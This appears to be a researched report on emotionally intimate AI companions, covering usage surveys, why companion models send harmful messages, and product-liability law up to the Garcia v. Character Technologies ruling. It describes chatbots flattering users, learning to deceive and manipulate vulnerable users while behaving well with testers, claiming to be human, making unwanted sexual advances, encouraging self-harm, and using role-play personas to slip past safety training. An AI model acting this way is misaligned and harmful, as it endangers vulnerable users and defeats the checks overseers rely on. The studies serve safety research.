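# Why companies avoid emotionally intimate AI products: liability and reputation when a companion model sends harmful messages

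## What is an intimate AI product, and what does its maker risk?

An intimate AI product is one that invites emotional or romantic attachment. Some are AI companions, chatbots designed or marketed to sustain a personal relationship with the user as a friend, confidant or romantic partner. Replika and Character.AI are American examples. A general assistant with a romantic mode is also an intimate AI product. These products attract users because people trust and confide in them. They also sometimes send harmful messages, ones that encourage or assist self-harm, violence, abuse, delusion or the sexual exploitation of a minor. The maker may then face a lawsuit, an official investigation or public blame. Some companies have avoided or abandoned intimate products because of this risk, while others have kept building them.

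### Companion apps, general assistants and romantic modes

The clearest example of an intimate AI product is a dedicated companion app. According to *Uses and Abuses of Chatbot Companionship* (Psychiatric Times, 2026), companions have names, personalities and memories, and many let users choose the voice and whether the character may flirt. Most are free at first and charge later for extras such as voice calls and generated images, so the maker earns money when users keep coming back.

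A general assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude can also become an intimate product. Its maker sells it for work and information, but some users grow attached to it. Anthropic, which makes Claude, found emotional attachment in about 1 in 1,200 of the user conversations it examined, according to The Decoder. That share is small, but for an assistant with a very large number of users it still means many people.

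Other companies have deliberately added romance to an assistant. In 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, added companions to its Grok app, including one that pushed flirtatious and sexually explicit role-play. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) notes that the iPhone version of the app was reportedly rated for ages 12 and up at the time. A company that ships such a mode will have a much harder time than the maker of a general assistant arguing that it did not expect users to become attached.

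That argument may not help much, because several influential definitions disregard the maker's intention. Knox and colleagues count any AI system that provides companionship as a companion, whatever its designer meant it to do. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) defines a "companion chatbot" by its capability, as a system with a natural-language interface that gives adaptive, human-like responses and "is capable of meeting a user's social needs", including by sustaining a relationship across multiple interactions. The statute exempts customer-service bots, video-game characters that keep to the game, and simple voice-activated speakers, but not general assistants that people also use for company. According to *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026), five other states go further and cover any bot that simulates human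 conversation.

### How many people use them

*The Rise of AI Companions* (Rainie and Husser, 2026) provides the most informative recent measure for the United States. The polling firm YouGov screened about 4,000 adult internet users for the study in May 2026, and 27% were "companion users", meaning they use chatbots for emotional or social purposes. The share was 38% among those aged 30 to 49 and 14% among those over 65.

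The category of companion users is loose. As Newsday pointed out, it includes people who use a chatbot for entertainment or relationship advice. In a poll run by Elon University (2026), 45% of companion users told Rainie and Husser that AI was just a tool to them, like a search engine or calculator. Some 17% called it somewhat like a friend or confidant, and 9% had used it for romantic chat in the previous six months. That works out to roughly one in twenty online adults who see AI as somewhat like a friend, and one in forty who have recently used it for romantic chat. More companion users accepted the word "friend" when a question offered it directly, with 31% saying they considered their chatbot a friend. In the same poll, 38% of them agreed that they would feel a personal loss without AI.

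ChatGPT was the main chatbot for 54% of companion users, Google's Gemini for 27%, and Character.AI for 1%. Most of American adults' emotional use of chatbots therefore takes place on general assistants, whose makers have the most money and the most other business to lose.

Other surveys report different totals, mainly because they ask about different things. Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026) reports that one in ten US adults use chatbots for emotional support. In Verasight's *Few Americans have used AI companion apps* (2026), 35% of adults had tried a companion app and 8% called themselves frequent users. The Verasight figures are hard to reconcile with the tiny share for Character.AI, unless many respondents were thinking of ordinary chatbots.

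Young people report more use. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) describes a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, which found that 33% had used AI as a companion. These users were lonelier on average, but the survey could not establish whether loneliness led to companion use or the reverse. *Social AI Companions*, a risk assessment by the children's media charity Common Sense Media, reports that 72% of American teenagers had tried a companion at least once.

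### Why a maker cannot list its chatbot's messages in advance

The maker of a talking doll can listen to every recorded phrase before the doll goes on sale, but a chatbot's maker has no fixed set of replies to check because the model generates each one during the conversation. The model takes the text so far and computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The software picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the reply is complete.

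The probabilities come first from pretraining, in which the developer adjusts billions of numbers inside the model until it predicts each next token well across a huge collection of text. The text includes love letters, threats, fan fiction and forum posts by people in despair. A model that has learned to predict all of these can also produce them, even though no programmer wrote any dialogue for it.

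Next, the developer trains the model on human ratings. People compare two replies to the same message and mark the better one, and a second model learns to score replies to match these choices. In the usual formula, the chance that a rater prefers reply A to reply B is 1/(1 + e^−(a − b)), where a and b are their scores. Equal scores mean even odds, and a lead of two points means about 88%. The developer then adjusts the chat model so that its replies score higher. This makes rude or dangerous replies much rarer, but they remain possible because the training only shifts probabilities. Since people tend to like being agreed with, the training can also teach the model sycophancy, which Anthropic describes as a tendency to give users the answer they would like in place of the true and helpful one.

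The operator, the company that runs the app, writes instructions that the model receives before every conversation and that the user normally does not see. These set the persona, or character, that the model presents: a name, a temperament, a backstory and some forbidden topics. Users also add their own instructions. Among the companion users Rainie and Husser surveyed, 28% had told their chatbot how to treat or respond to them, and 16% had given it personality traits. On Character.AI, members of the public wrote the characters, so the company was answerable for personas its staff had not written.

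Lastly, the conversation itself shapes the model's replies. A chat model keeps no memory between replies, so the software resends as many earlier messages as will fit each time, and companion apps often add stored notes from previous weeks. The five-hundredth reply therefore depends on much of what came before, including any mood or fiction the user and the model have built up. Memory is also a large part of the appeal. Psychiatric Times argues that a system that remembers a user's history and disclosures feels more like a relationship and deepens emotional dependence.

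Testers can check only a sample of the replies a companion model might give. A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has 10^500 possible replies of 100 tokens. Nearly all of them are gibberish, but the sensible ones are still far too many for anyone to read, and the same message can draw a different reply on a second try. A maker may therefore know that some harmful messages will reach users without knowing which messages or which users.

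### From Tay to the first deaths

In March 2016, Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot with the persona of a teenage girl, on Twitter. Users fed it racist and abusive material, Tay posted similar material in turn, and Microsoft withdrew it within a day and apologised. The incident damaged Microsoft's reputation. Tay talked to many people in public, where anyone could see its worst messages.

The San Francisco company Luka released Replika in 2017 as an AI friend to talk to in private, and many users came to treat it as a partner. Knox and colleagues reprint a post from about 2022 by a user who knew Replika was a program but still worried about what would become of "her" if the conversations stopped. In February 2023 Italy's data protection authority intervened, partly out of concern for children, and Luka removed erotic role-play. Users responded with grief and anger, which showed that taking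 intimacy away can hurt customers too.

That same month, Microsoft's new Bing chatbot told a *New York Times* columnist during a long conversation that it loved him and urged him to leave his wife. Bing was marketed as a search product, not a companion. Microsoft responded by capping conversations at five exchanges. The limit was crude but logical, because each reply depends heavily on the messages before it.

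The first widely reported death followed within weeks. A Belgian man took his own life after weeks of conversation with a character on the companion app Chai, and press accounts cited in *Stealing Hearts, and Data* (Browning, 2026) describe messages from the chatbot encouraging him. In the United States, a Florida mother sued Character.AI and Google over the death of her fourteen-year-old son, and the companies settled in January 2026. In 2025, a seventy-six-year-old man with cognitive deficits after a stroke left home to meet "Big sis Billie", a Meta chatbot persona, and died after a fall on the way. According to the Reuters investigation that Browning relies on, the chatbot had repeatedly told him it was a real woman and had given him an address.

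These cases differ widely in what they can prove. A transcript shows what the chatbot sent but not what would have happened without it, and if the case settles, no court decides that question.

### What the maker stands to lose

Damages and settlements are the most obvious loss. A court may order the maker to compensate an injured user or a bereaved family, and many defendants settle to avoid a trial. Statutes can add to these costs. Under California's law, a person injured by a violation can recover actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, plus reasonable legal fees. The fees probably matter more than the $1,000 because they make small claims worth a lawyer's time.

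Governments can also impose penalties and orders without waiting for someone to sue. Italy's authority fined Luka €5 million in 2025. Browning reports that the fine was for data-protection failures, including the lack of a valid legal basis for using people's data and of any way to verify age. The authority also ordered Luka to give Italian users an updated privacy policy and to plan a way for them to report inappropriate content. Such an order may cost a company more than the fine, because it can require changes to the product and stop sales in a whole country.

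Third, a maker can lose trust and partners even if it is never found at fault. Common Sense Media rated companions an "unacceptable" risk for minors and advised that nobody under 18 use them. Parents, schools and advertisers can act on that judgment at once. Investors also receive warnings, sometimes from the company itself. When SpaceX, xAI's parent, filed to sell shares to the public in 2026, it listed Grok's "Spicy" image mode and "Unhinged" voice mode among its business risks, PC Gamer reported. In the same filing, the company warned of lawsuits, liability and the loss of access to certain markets, according to Satter, Wang and Dastin. That warning concerned sexualised images, including images of children, rather than companion messages, and companies list many risks that they do not expect to materialise. Still, the company told its own investors that a deliberately unrestrained product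 could harm the rest of the business.

The last loss is the cost of controls, which a careful maker pays even if nothing goes wrong. Twelve American states had passed companion-chatbot laws by September 2026. According to Tobey and colleagues, all twelve require the provider to disclose that the user is talking to an AI system and to have a protocol for detecting suicidal statements and referring the user to help. Colorado and Georgia also require commercially reasonable efforts to estimate users' ages, though Georgia does so only where the risk of sexually explicit content warrants it. The expense includes engineers, reviewers and lost business. When Character.AI barred users under 18 from open-ended chats, some of its most devoted users protested that they were losing the only "person" who listened.

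The four losses are connected. A lawsuit can put transcripts in the news, and a news story can prompt an investigation. A maker spends money on controls to make these other three losses less likely. In principle, a company will offer an intimate product when it expects the revenue to exceed the cost of controls plus any remaining losses, and it will add a control when the control saves more than it costs. The lawsuits, laws and company decisions of the past three years can help show whether companies behave this way, and in particular whether these risks keep companies out of the market and make the remaining products safer. The effect on safety is harder to establish. The Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026) found little scientific evidence so far that particular design features cause emotional harm across a population, though evidence of a correlation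 between chatbot use and such harm is growing. It also found a lack of independent safety testing and incident reporting for commercial chatbots, so outsiders have few ways to check whether a product has become safer.

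## Why does a companion model produce harmful messages, and how often?

A companion model produces harmful messages largely because the features that make it appealing also weaken its safeguards. Developers train it to win approval, operators instruct it to stay in character, and users confide in it for hours. Stored memories and training for sexual content may add to the problem, though there is less evidence for both. How often this happens depends heavily on the product. In tests with simulated suicidal users in mid-2026, Character.AI, Replika and Grok sent several times as many harmful messages as the OpenAI and Anthropic models. The rate in ordinary use is unknown outside the companies.

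### Training on approval

If a developer trains a model to please the people who rate it, the model may learn to please them in harmful ways. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) tested this with simulated users. They used reinforcement learning to make models more likely to give replies that the users rated highly. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. Even when only 2% of the users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving properly with everyone else, so a tester posing as an average user would probably have noticed nothing.

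That experiment used feedback far easier to exploit than the mixture of signals a large developer uses. Real human ratings show a weaker pull towards agreement. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three public collections of ratings. In one that Anthropic released, raters chose the more agreeable reply 35.5% of the time and the less agreeable one 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 percentage points. Ties made up the rest. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, a public site where users vote between two models' replies, and only 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which draws on raters in five countries.

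Much of this agreement was also appropriate, because the user was right. The cases where the user made an invalid claim about morality or another person are more worrying. In those cases, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, but raters in Community Alignment slightly favoured the less agreeable reply. Who the raters are and what the developer asks them therefore seem to matter a great deal.

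A weak preference can still have a large effect, because reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) can amplify it. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) notes that most earlier evidence for this was observational, and offers a formal account in which a bias in the ratings becomes a bias in the learned score and then a larger bias in the model. The standard training formula, which rewards high scores but penalises the model for moving away from its starting point, shows how this could happen. If β is the strength of the penalty, the ideal result multiplies each reply's original probability by a factor proportional to e^(score/β).

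Suppose raters prefer an agreeable reply to a corrective one 55% of the time. Under the usual formula for converting preferences to scores, the agreeable reply scores about 0.2 higher. With β at 0.1, training multiplies the odds of the agreeable reply by e², or about 7.4. A model that agreed half the time before training would agree 88% of the time afterwards. These figures are illustrative, and other reward signals can offset the effect.

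Developers also use AI models as raters, and the instructions they write for these raters can create a similar bias. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained two versions of a small open model, Llama 3.2 3B. The scoring instructions for the first version stressed values such as supportiveness and empathy, while those for the second played the same values down. After 1,000 training steps, the first version agreed inappropriately 2.95 percentage points more often than the second. The effect was modest even though the researchers had picked values likely to produce it, but a companion's maker would naturally ask for these values.

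Commercial goals may also contribute to harmful messages. Knox and colleagues list optimisation for engagement as one possible cause of harmful traits, a hypothesis they did not test. They note that the developers of XiaoIce, a popular Chinese companion, explicitly optimised it for engagement.

A companion model can do harm by agreeing with a user, even without hostile or shocking language. *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2026) reports a test of Replika with simulated vulnerable users. Of Replika's 372 replies to a user with an eating disorder, 26.6% were harmful. Some sounded kind but promised to support the user's plan to restrict food. Another simulated user said they drank every night to cope with flashbacks, and Replika offered to help "keep this going". Replies that redirected the user or set a boundary were rarely harmful, but only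 five of the 372 did either. The scenarios written specifically for a user with an anxiety disorder produced no harmful replies, so the danger varied a lot with what the user wanted support for.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented case of sycophancy in a released product is an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI released the update over 24 and 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The company changed the model's standing instructions late on 27 April, and the next day it began a rollback to the previous version, which took about a day.

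The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including better use of memory and fresher data. It also added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that together these changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. In its first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI promised to give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. OpenAI called its diagnosis an early assessment and did not report a test that removed each change in turn, so the thumbs-up explanation is plausible but unproven.

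OpenAI's tests before release had mostly looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the company had no release test for sycophancy and decided to trust the users' response. It later called this the wrong decision. The user trial was unlikely to catch the fault, because users tend to like a sycophantic model at first.

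Afterwards, OpenAI added sycophancy tests to its release process and said personality problems could block a launch. It also acknowledged that people had begun using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which had not been a primary focus of its safety work.

### Role-play and the assistant persona

Safety training mostly teaches a model to behave well as one character, the helpful assistant, but a companion's operator tells it to play a different one. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) measures how far a model has moved from the assistant character. The researchers recorded the activations of three open models, which are the internal numbers a model produces as it writes, while the models played 275 roles, such as a consultant, a bard and a ghost. They then subtracted the average for the roles from the average for the ordinary assistant. The difference is a direction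 in the space of activations, called the Assistant Axis, and a reply's position along it shows how assistant-like the model is at that moment.

Companion personas probably start some distance from a model's assistant persona. In Google's Gemma 2, "romantic" was among the five traits, out of 240, least similar to the assistant, but Lu and colleagues did not test any companion products.

Giving a model a role can make it much more likely to produce harmful replies. When the researchers asked the three models harmful questions directly, between 0.5% and 4.5% of the replies were harmful. When they first assigned a persona likely to comply, the share rose to between 65.3% and 88.5%. These figures show how far a role can override safety training, but the personas came from a collection of deliberate attacks, and most companion users don't attempt such attacks.

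In a second experiment with a wider range of roles, the researchers gave the model a role and an unrelated question, then asked one of 440 harmful questions. The further the first reply lay from the assistant end, the more often the second reply was harmful, with a correlation of 0.39 to 0.52. An angel and a demon lay about equally far from the assistant, but the demon produced more harmful replies. A gentle companion persona may therefore be fairly safe, though it is less safe than the assistant persona, which very rarely led to harmful replies.

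Some models also write out their reasoning before they reply, which can show how role-play affects the reply. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) found that a large model from Alibaba often justified harmful replies in its reasoning by classing the conversation as fiction or role-play. In one case, according to the model's written reasoning, it could not claim to be sentient "in a scientific sense" but could do so within the story. The user may not regard the conversation as fiction. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) reports that some conversations appeared to begin as role-play or fiction and gradually turned into sincere delusional belief.

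### Long conversations and persona drift

A model can also leave the assistant character without being told to, which is called persona drift. Lu and colleagues had other AI models play the user in 100 conversations on each of four subjects, with up to 15 turns per conversation. The three models they tested stayed close to the assistant persona when helping with code or writing, but drifted far from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical ones about AI. Two triggers, both routine in conversations with a companion, were emotional disclosures by a vulnerable user and demands that the model describe its own inner experience.

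In one example, a simulated user in distress grew attached to Meta's Llama 3.3. The model was cautious at first, but later claimed a special bond with the user. When the user spoke of leaving the world behind, the model endorsed the idea. In another conversation, the user vowed never to talk to anyone else, and Alibaba's Qwen 3 promised to be with the user forever.

To check whether drift helps cause such replies, the researchers prevented it. They replaced the activations h with h − v·min(⟨h,v⟩ − τ, 0), where v is the Assistant Axis and τ is a minimum position along it. This changes the activations only when they fall below the minimum, and then moves them back up to it. Harmful replies to the persona attacks fell by nearly 60% without reducing scores on four tests of ability, and in both example conversations the model suggested that the user seek out other people. This is fairly strong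 evidence that drift is a cause, at least in these models. But all three models were smaller and older than the leading commercial ones, and the users were simulated. A companion's maker may also be reluctant to hold its product to an assistant persona when customers are paying for a different character.

It is less clear whether the length of a conversation itself causes the harm. Lu and colleagues found that the user's latest message largely predicted where the next reply fell on the axis (R² of 0.53 to 0.77, where 1 would be perfect prediction). This suggests that the subject matters more than the number of turns. But the conversations were short compared with those of companion users, and the latest message depends on what came before.

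*DelusionEval* provides better evidence on the effect of conversation length because it uses real conversations. Moore, Mock and colleagues took 589 excerpts from the chat histories of 18 people who had experienced delusions and psychological harm while using chatbots. They gave each model the conversation up to one of the user's messages and had it write the next reply, which another AI model then scored. With excerpts of up to 20 messages, GPT-5.4 failed to discourage self-harm in 30.0% of the relevant replies. When the researchers added 350 earlier messages, the figure rose to 41.1%.

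Part of this could be imitation, since the earlier messages contained bad replies for the model to copy. The researchers adjusted for how often the same behaviour had already appeared. Every 100 extra messages still raised the rate of delusional replies by about four percentage points and of relationship-affirming replies by about six, and lowered the rate of discouraging harm by about four. They found no clear effect on sycophancy or on assistance with harm. Longer conversations seem to have reduced the model's efforts to discourage harm more than they increased its assistance with it.

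Imitation contributes to harmful messages. *The Dynamics of Delusion* found that the strongest influence in delusional conversations was that of the chatbot's earlier messages on its later ones. The paper therefore recommends testing both whether a chatbot avoids sending a bad message and whether it can recover after sending one.

### Memory between sessions

Companion apps often keep notes from earlier sessions, so a dark theme could in principle carry over from one session to the next. In the closest experiment, Bhattacharjee and colleagues wrote 3,298 messages designed to draw inappropriate agreement and sent them to 14 models. Placing a matching profile of the user directly before the message raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 percentage points. An earlier conversation full of personal detail also raised it, even when the details belonged to someone else. A long stretch of neutral,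 analytical text lowered it slightly, so added length alone did not explain the increases.

OpenAI similarly reported after the GPT-4o episode that it had seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases but had no evidence of a broad increase. Neither source tested whether despair in one session makes the next session more dangerous.

Some users have carried a persona between sessions by hand. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) describes a person who repeatedly engaged in sexual role-play with a chatbot and asked it for a message that would preserve its personality despite the safeguards. The chatbot supplied one, and the user pasted and revised it in conversation after conversation. A memory feature could do something similar automatically.

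*DelusionEval* did not include memory features, which may have made models look safer than they are in real use. When the researchers had GPT-4o answer the old messages again, 50.3% of its replies were delusional, compared with 86.2% in the original transcripts, most of which also came from GPT-4o. Missing memories and operator instructions may explain some of the difference. Selection also explains some of it, because the researchers had chosen these excerpts for their harmful replies, and new replies to the same messages would tend to be milder.

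### Training for explicit content

The evidence that erotic training causes unwanted messages comes mainly from Replika's history. In *The Dark Side of AI Companionship*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) collected 35,390 posts and conversation excerpts that Replika users shared on Reddit between 2017 and 2023. They found 1,678 instances of sexual misconduct by the chatbot, making it the second most common harmful behaviour, after misinformation. Replika had offered erotic role-play only to paying adults, but people who regarded it as just a friend, including some minors, reported sexual advances that continued after they refused.

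One likely explanation is that training a model to send sexual replies to subscribers also makes it more likely to send them to everyone else. Users' ratings or the app's instructions could have had the same effect, and Zhang and colleagues could not tell from outside the company which of these was responsible. A proper test would be to train the same model with and without explicit material and compare the results. OpenAI has since had difficulty training an erotic mode.

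Romantic conversations may also lead to other unwanted messages. In the chat logs that Moore, Anthis and colleagues studied, after a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely to express romantic interest within the next three messages. It was also 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply that it was sentient. Conversations continued for more than twice as long, on average, after a romantic message. These are correlations, and users' existing deep attachment to the chatbot could explain all three.

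### Kinds of harmful message

Zhang and colleagues sorted the harmful behaviour they found into six categories:

| Category | Share of harmful instances | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Harassment and violence | 34.3% | Unwanted sexual advances, simulated assault, approval of crime |
| Relational transgression | 25.9% | Dismissing feelings, controlling or manipulating the user, "infidelity" |
| Misinformation | 18.7% | False facts, false claims about being human |
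| Verbal abuse and hate | 9.4% | Insults, prejudice |
| Substance abuse and self-harm | 7.4% | Encouraging drug use or self-harm |
| Privacy violations | 4.1% | Claims to be spying on someone |

This broad idea of harm includes a wrong answer about which sport the French Open is and a chatbot asking the user to buy it a necklace. Messages about self-harm and suicide, which feature in the best-known lawsuits, made up only 2.9% of the total.

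The researchers also classified the chatbot's role by who started the harmful behaviour and how directly the chatbot took part. When the chatbot starts it, the chatbot is a perpetrator if it commits the act itself and an instigator if it urges the user on. When the user starts it, the chatbot is a facilitator if it actively helps and an enabler if it only encourages or approves. A company will find it harder to blame the user when its chatbot started the harmful behaviour.

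A list of bad messages can miss harm that builds up through ordinary ones. Knox and colleagues instead list 18 potentially harmful traits of companions, such as the lack of a natural end to the relationship. Some Replika users have described feeling guilty at the thought of "abandoning" a companion, which a filter for dangerous phrases would not detect.

### What real conversations show about frequency

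Zhang and colleagues found harmful behaviour in 29.3% of their Replika material, most of which an AI model sorted. In the 2,000 items that the researchers coded by hand, the figure was 22.7%. Neither figure is the rate for a typical conversation, because people post screenshots of exchanges that are unusually funny, touching or disturbing.

The logs from Moore, Anthis and colleagues are more complete but come from an even less typical group. The researchers analysed 391,562 messages from 19 people who reported psychological harm, most of them exchanged with GPT-4o. Users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm in 69 messages. The chatbot discouraged self-harm in 56.4% of these cases and encouraged or assisted it in 9.9%, or about seven. Users expressed violent thoughts in another 82 messages. The chatbot encouraged these thoughts in a third of cases, according to the paper's introduction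 and chart, though one passage gives 17%. The study shows that such replies occur repeatedly in conversations that go badly wrong, but it cannot show how many conversations do.

Common Sense Media's conclusion that companions pose an "unacceptable" risk to minors has a similar limit. Its testers talked with the apps and reported the dangerous replies they received. This is a reasonable way to find out how a product will respond to a determined or unlucky teenager, but it does not measure how often dangerous replies occur.

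### How many users are at risk

In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025), OpenAI estimated from its own traffic that about 0.15% of ChatGPT users in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent. It estimated that another 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, which OpenAI treats as a sign of emotional reliance. These groups overlap, so the percentages cannot be added together.

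ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users in October 2025, and 0.15% of them is 1.2 million people. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026, and at the same rate the number would be 1.8 million. But the rate and the later user count are almost a year apart, and the rate may have changed as the user base grew.

These estimates are also uncertain. OpenAI warns that when a condition is rare, even an accurate detector may flag more healthy people than ill ones. If its system wrongly flagged one in 1,000 users, those errors would account for two-thirds of the 0.15%. The system must also miss some people who hide their distress or describe it indirectly.

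The 1.8 million figure counts users in distress who might be hurt by a bad answer, not harmful replies, and many of those users may have received a good answer. OpenAI also reported that its updated GPT-5 model complied with the company's rules in 91% of difficult test conversations about suicide and self-harm. Applying the remaining 9% to the 1.8 million would be a mistake, because the company chose test conversations that were likely to produce failures.

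The estimates still matter for a maker's legal risk. If one in 10,000 of those 1.8 million people received a seriously harmful reply, that would be 180 people in a week.

### How recent models score, and whether the problem has shrunk

*Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (Liao, Lim and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct comparison of companion apps with general assistants. Between May and July 2026, the team, from Singapore's media regulator and the research group FAR.AI, ran 960 conversations of 20 turns each with publicly available products. An AI model played six people, from teenagers to an elderly person, each at two stages, one with suicidal thoughts and one with an explicit plan. A second model, GPT-5.4, then flagged replies for nine kinds of harmful behaviour, such as validating harmful beliefs or displacing human contact. One reply could receive several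 flags.

Companion apps averaged 15.1 flags per conversation and general assistants averaged 5.0, though the assistants varied widely. Grok 4.3 averaged 12.0, about as bad as the better companion results, while GPT-5.5 averaged 2.1 and Claude Sonnet 5 averaged 1.4. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro fell in between. Once the user had a plan, the companion apps more often glorified suicide, urged the user on or supplied dangerous information.

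Even with GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, which were among the best products, almost half of the conversations contained at least one flag, although most of these were isolated misjudgements.

The study has some weaknesses. Six experts reviewed the definitions of harmful behaviour but not the labels GPT-5.4 assigned, and an OpenAI model was judging an OpenAI product. One of the three Character.AI characters was a "Bully Cheerleader" that the researchers chose as an adversarial case, which probably raised the companion average. Even so, the gap is too large for these problems to explain easily, and Replika and the friendlier characters were also in the high-harm group.

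*DelusionEval* allows a comparison over time, because its researchers gave the same conversations to older and newer models. The table shows the percentage of replies with each behaviour, in excerpts chosen because that behaviour had occurred there:

| Model | Endorsed a delusion | Expressed romantic interest | Assisted self-harm | Discouraged self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 18.5 | 35.2 | 1.0 | 16.6 |
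| GPT-4o | 36.7 | 50.0 | 3.0 | 30.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.2 | 21.1 | 0.0 | 70.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12.3 | 31.1 | 0.0 | 47.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59.8 | 58.2 | 3.0 | 25.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32.1 | 59.2 | 0.0 | 37.4 |
| Grok 4.20 | 62.3 | 71.9 | 7.0 | 37.4 |

OpenAI's models have clearly improved since GPT-4o, though GPT-4o itself was worse than the older GPT-4 Turbo on three of the four measures. Google's newer model endorsed delusions about half as often as its predecessor but expressed romantic interest just as often. Grok 4.20 did worst on the first three measures. Larger models were not reliably safer. Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 4.5 expressed romantic interest in 10.7% of replies, about a third of the rate for the larger Claude Opus 4.7.

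The scores are quite noisy, since the AI judge's method had matched human judgments only 78% of the time in earlier checks. OpenAI and Google helped fund the work. But OpenAI's own tests support the same conclusion. Clinicians found 39% to 52% fewer undesirable replies from the October 2025 version of GPT-5 than from GPT-4o, depending on the subject. They disagreed with one another roughly a quarter of the time, which limits how precisely anyone can score these conversations.

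The problem has shrunk in some general assistants, most clearly in OpenAI's, but remains serious in Grok. OpenAI's improvement followed the GPT-4o episode and several lawsuits, but it also coincided with better models and more research, so the timing alone does not show that legal risk caused it. The companion apps have no comparable record. Character.AI and Replika update their models without publishing version numbers, and the older Replika screenshots and the 2026 simulations measure different things. Outsiders can tell that these apps performed badly in the summer of 2026, but not whether they had been worse before.

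## Can a company be held liable in court for what its companion says?

In principle, a company can be liable for what its companion says, but by late October 2026 no American court had found a chatbot company liable for a death or an injury, according to *ai chatbot lawsuits* (Moen, 2026), which summarises court dockets for an app maker. A federal judge in Florida let most of a bereaved mother's claims go forward in May 2025, but the parties settled before trial. More than a dozen suits against OpenAI are still pending. They raise four largely open questions: whether a chatbot is a product, whether its replies are protected speech, whether the internet-immunity law Section 230 covers them, and whether a maker can be the legal cause of a suicide.

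### What a plaintiff must prove

Most of these suits combine claims for strict product liability, negligence and wrongful death. State law governs all three, so the details vary, but in each the plaintiff must show that the necessary facts are more likely true than not. This is a much lower standard than the one used in criminal trials.

Under strict product liability, a maker pays for injuries from a defective product even if the maker was careful. The plaintiff must prove that the defendant supplied a product, that it was defective when it left the defendant's control, and that the defect caused the injury. The companion cases mainly allege design defects (flaws in how the maker planned the product) and failure to warn of a danger the maker knew or should have known about.

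Many of the OpenAI cases are in California, where a plaintiff can prove a design defect by showing either that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect or that its design caused the injury. Under the second test, the maker must then prove that the design's benefits outweighed its risks. A jury can consider how likely and serious the danger was, and whether a safer design was practical. OpenAI might therefore have to justify features such as long-term memory or a warm, humanlike manner.

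Negligence depends on the maker's conduct. The plaintiff must prove that the maker owed a duty of care, fell short of it, and caused the harm by doing so. In 1947 Judge Learned Hand gave a formula for carelessness. Omitting a precaution is careless if B < P × L, where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm it would prevent, and L is the size of that harm. Suppose a reliable age check costs $2 million a year and removes a 10% yearly chance of a death that a jury would value at $30 million. P × L is then $3 million, which is more than B, so leaving out the check would be careless. Juries rarely do this calculation, and nobody outside the companies has a good estimate of P, but lawyers argue about roughly this comparison.

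A wrongful-death claim lets relatives recover for their own losses when someone else's wrong caused the death. A survival action lets the estate pursue claims the dead person could have brought. Both require proof of an underlying wrong, such as negligence or a defective design.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, in October 2024 over the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. She also sued Google and Character's founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas. The US District Court for the Middle District of Florida summarised her allegations in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025). She alleged that Sewell downloaded the app in April 2023, when it was rated 12 and up. He talked mostly with characters based on *Game of Thrones*, and some of the conversations were romantic and sexual. One character asked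 him to stay faithful to her, and another presented itself as a licensed therapist. He became withdrawn and quit his basketball team. His real therapist did not know about the app and thought social media was the problem. He died in February 2024, moments after a character he felt he had fallen in love with urged him to "come home".

Garcia blamed the app's design as well as these messages. She alleged that the characters used human mannerisms and often insisted they were real people. She also alleged that the app did not confirm users' ages and gave users no way to report problems or exclude indecent content.

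The defendants asked Judge Anne Conway to dismiss the case. At that stage, a judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and decides only whether they could support a legal claim. On 20 May 2025, Conway allowed nearly all the claims to continue, including product liability, negligence, failure to warn and deceptive business practices. The defendants had objected to the failure-to-warn claim because Garcia had not shown that she usually read warnings or monitored her son's technology. Conway found no legal authority requiring her to show this, and ruled that it was enough for Garcia to allege that she would have kept Sewell off the app if she had known of its dangers.

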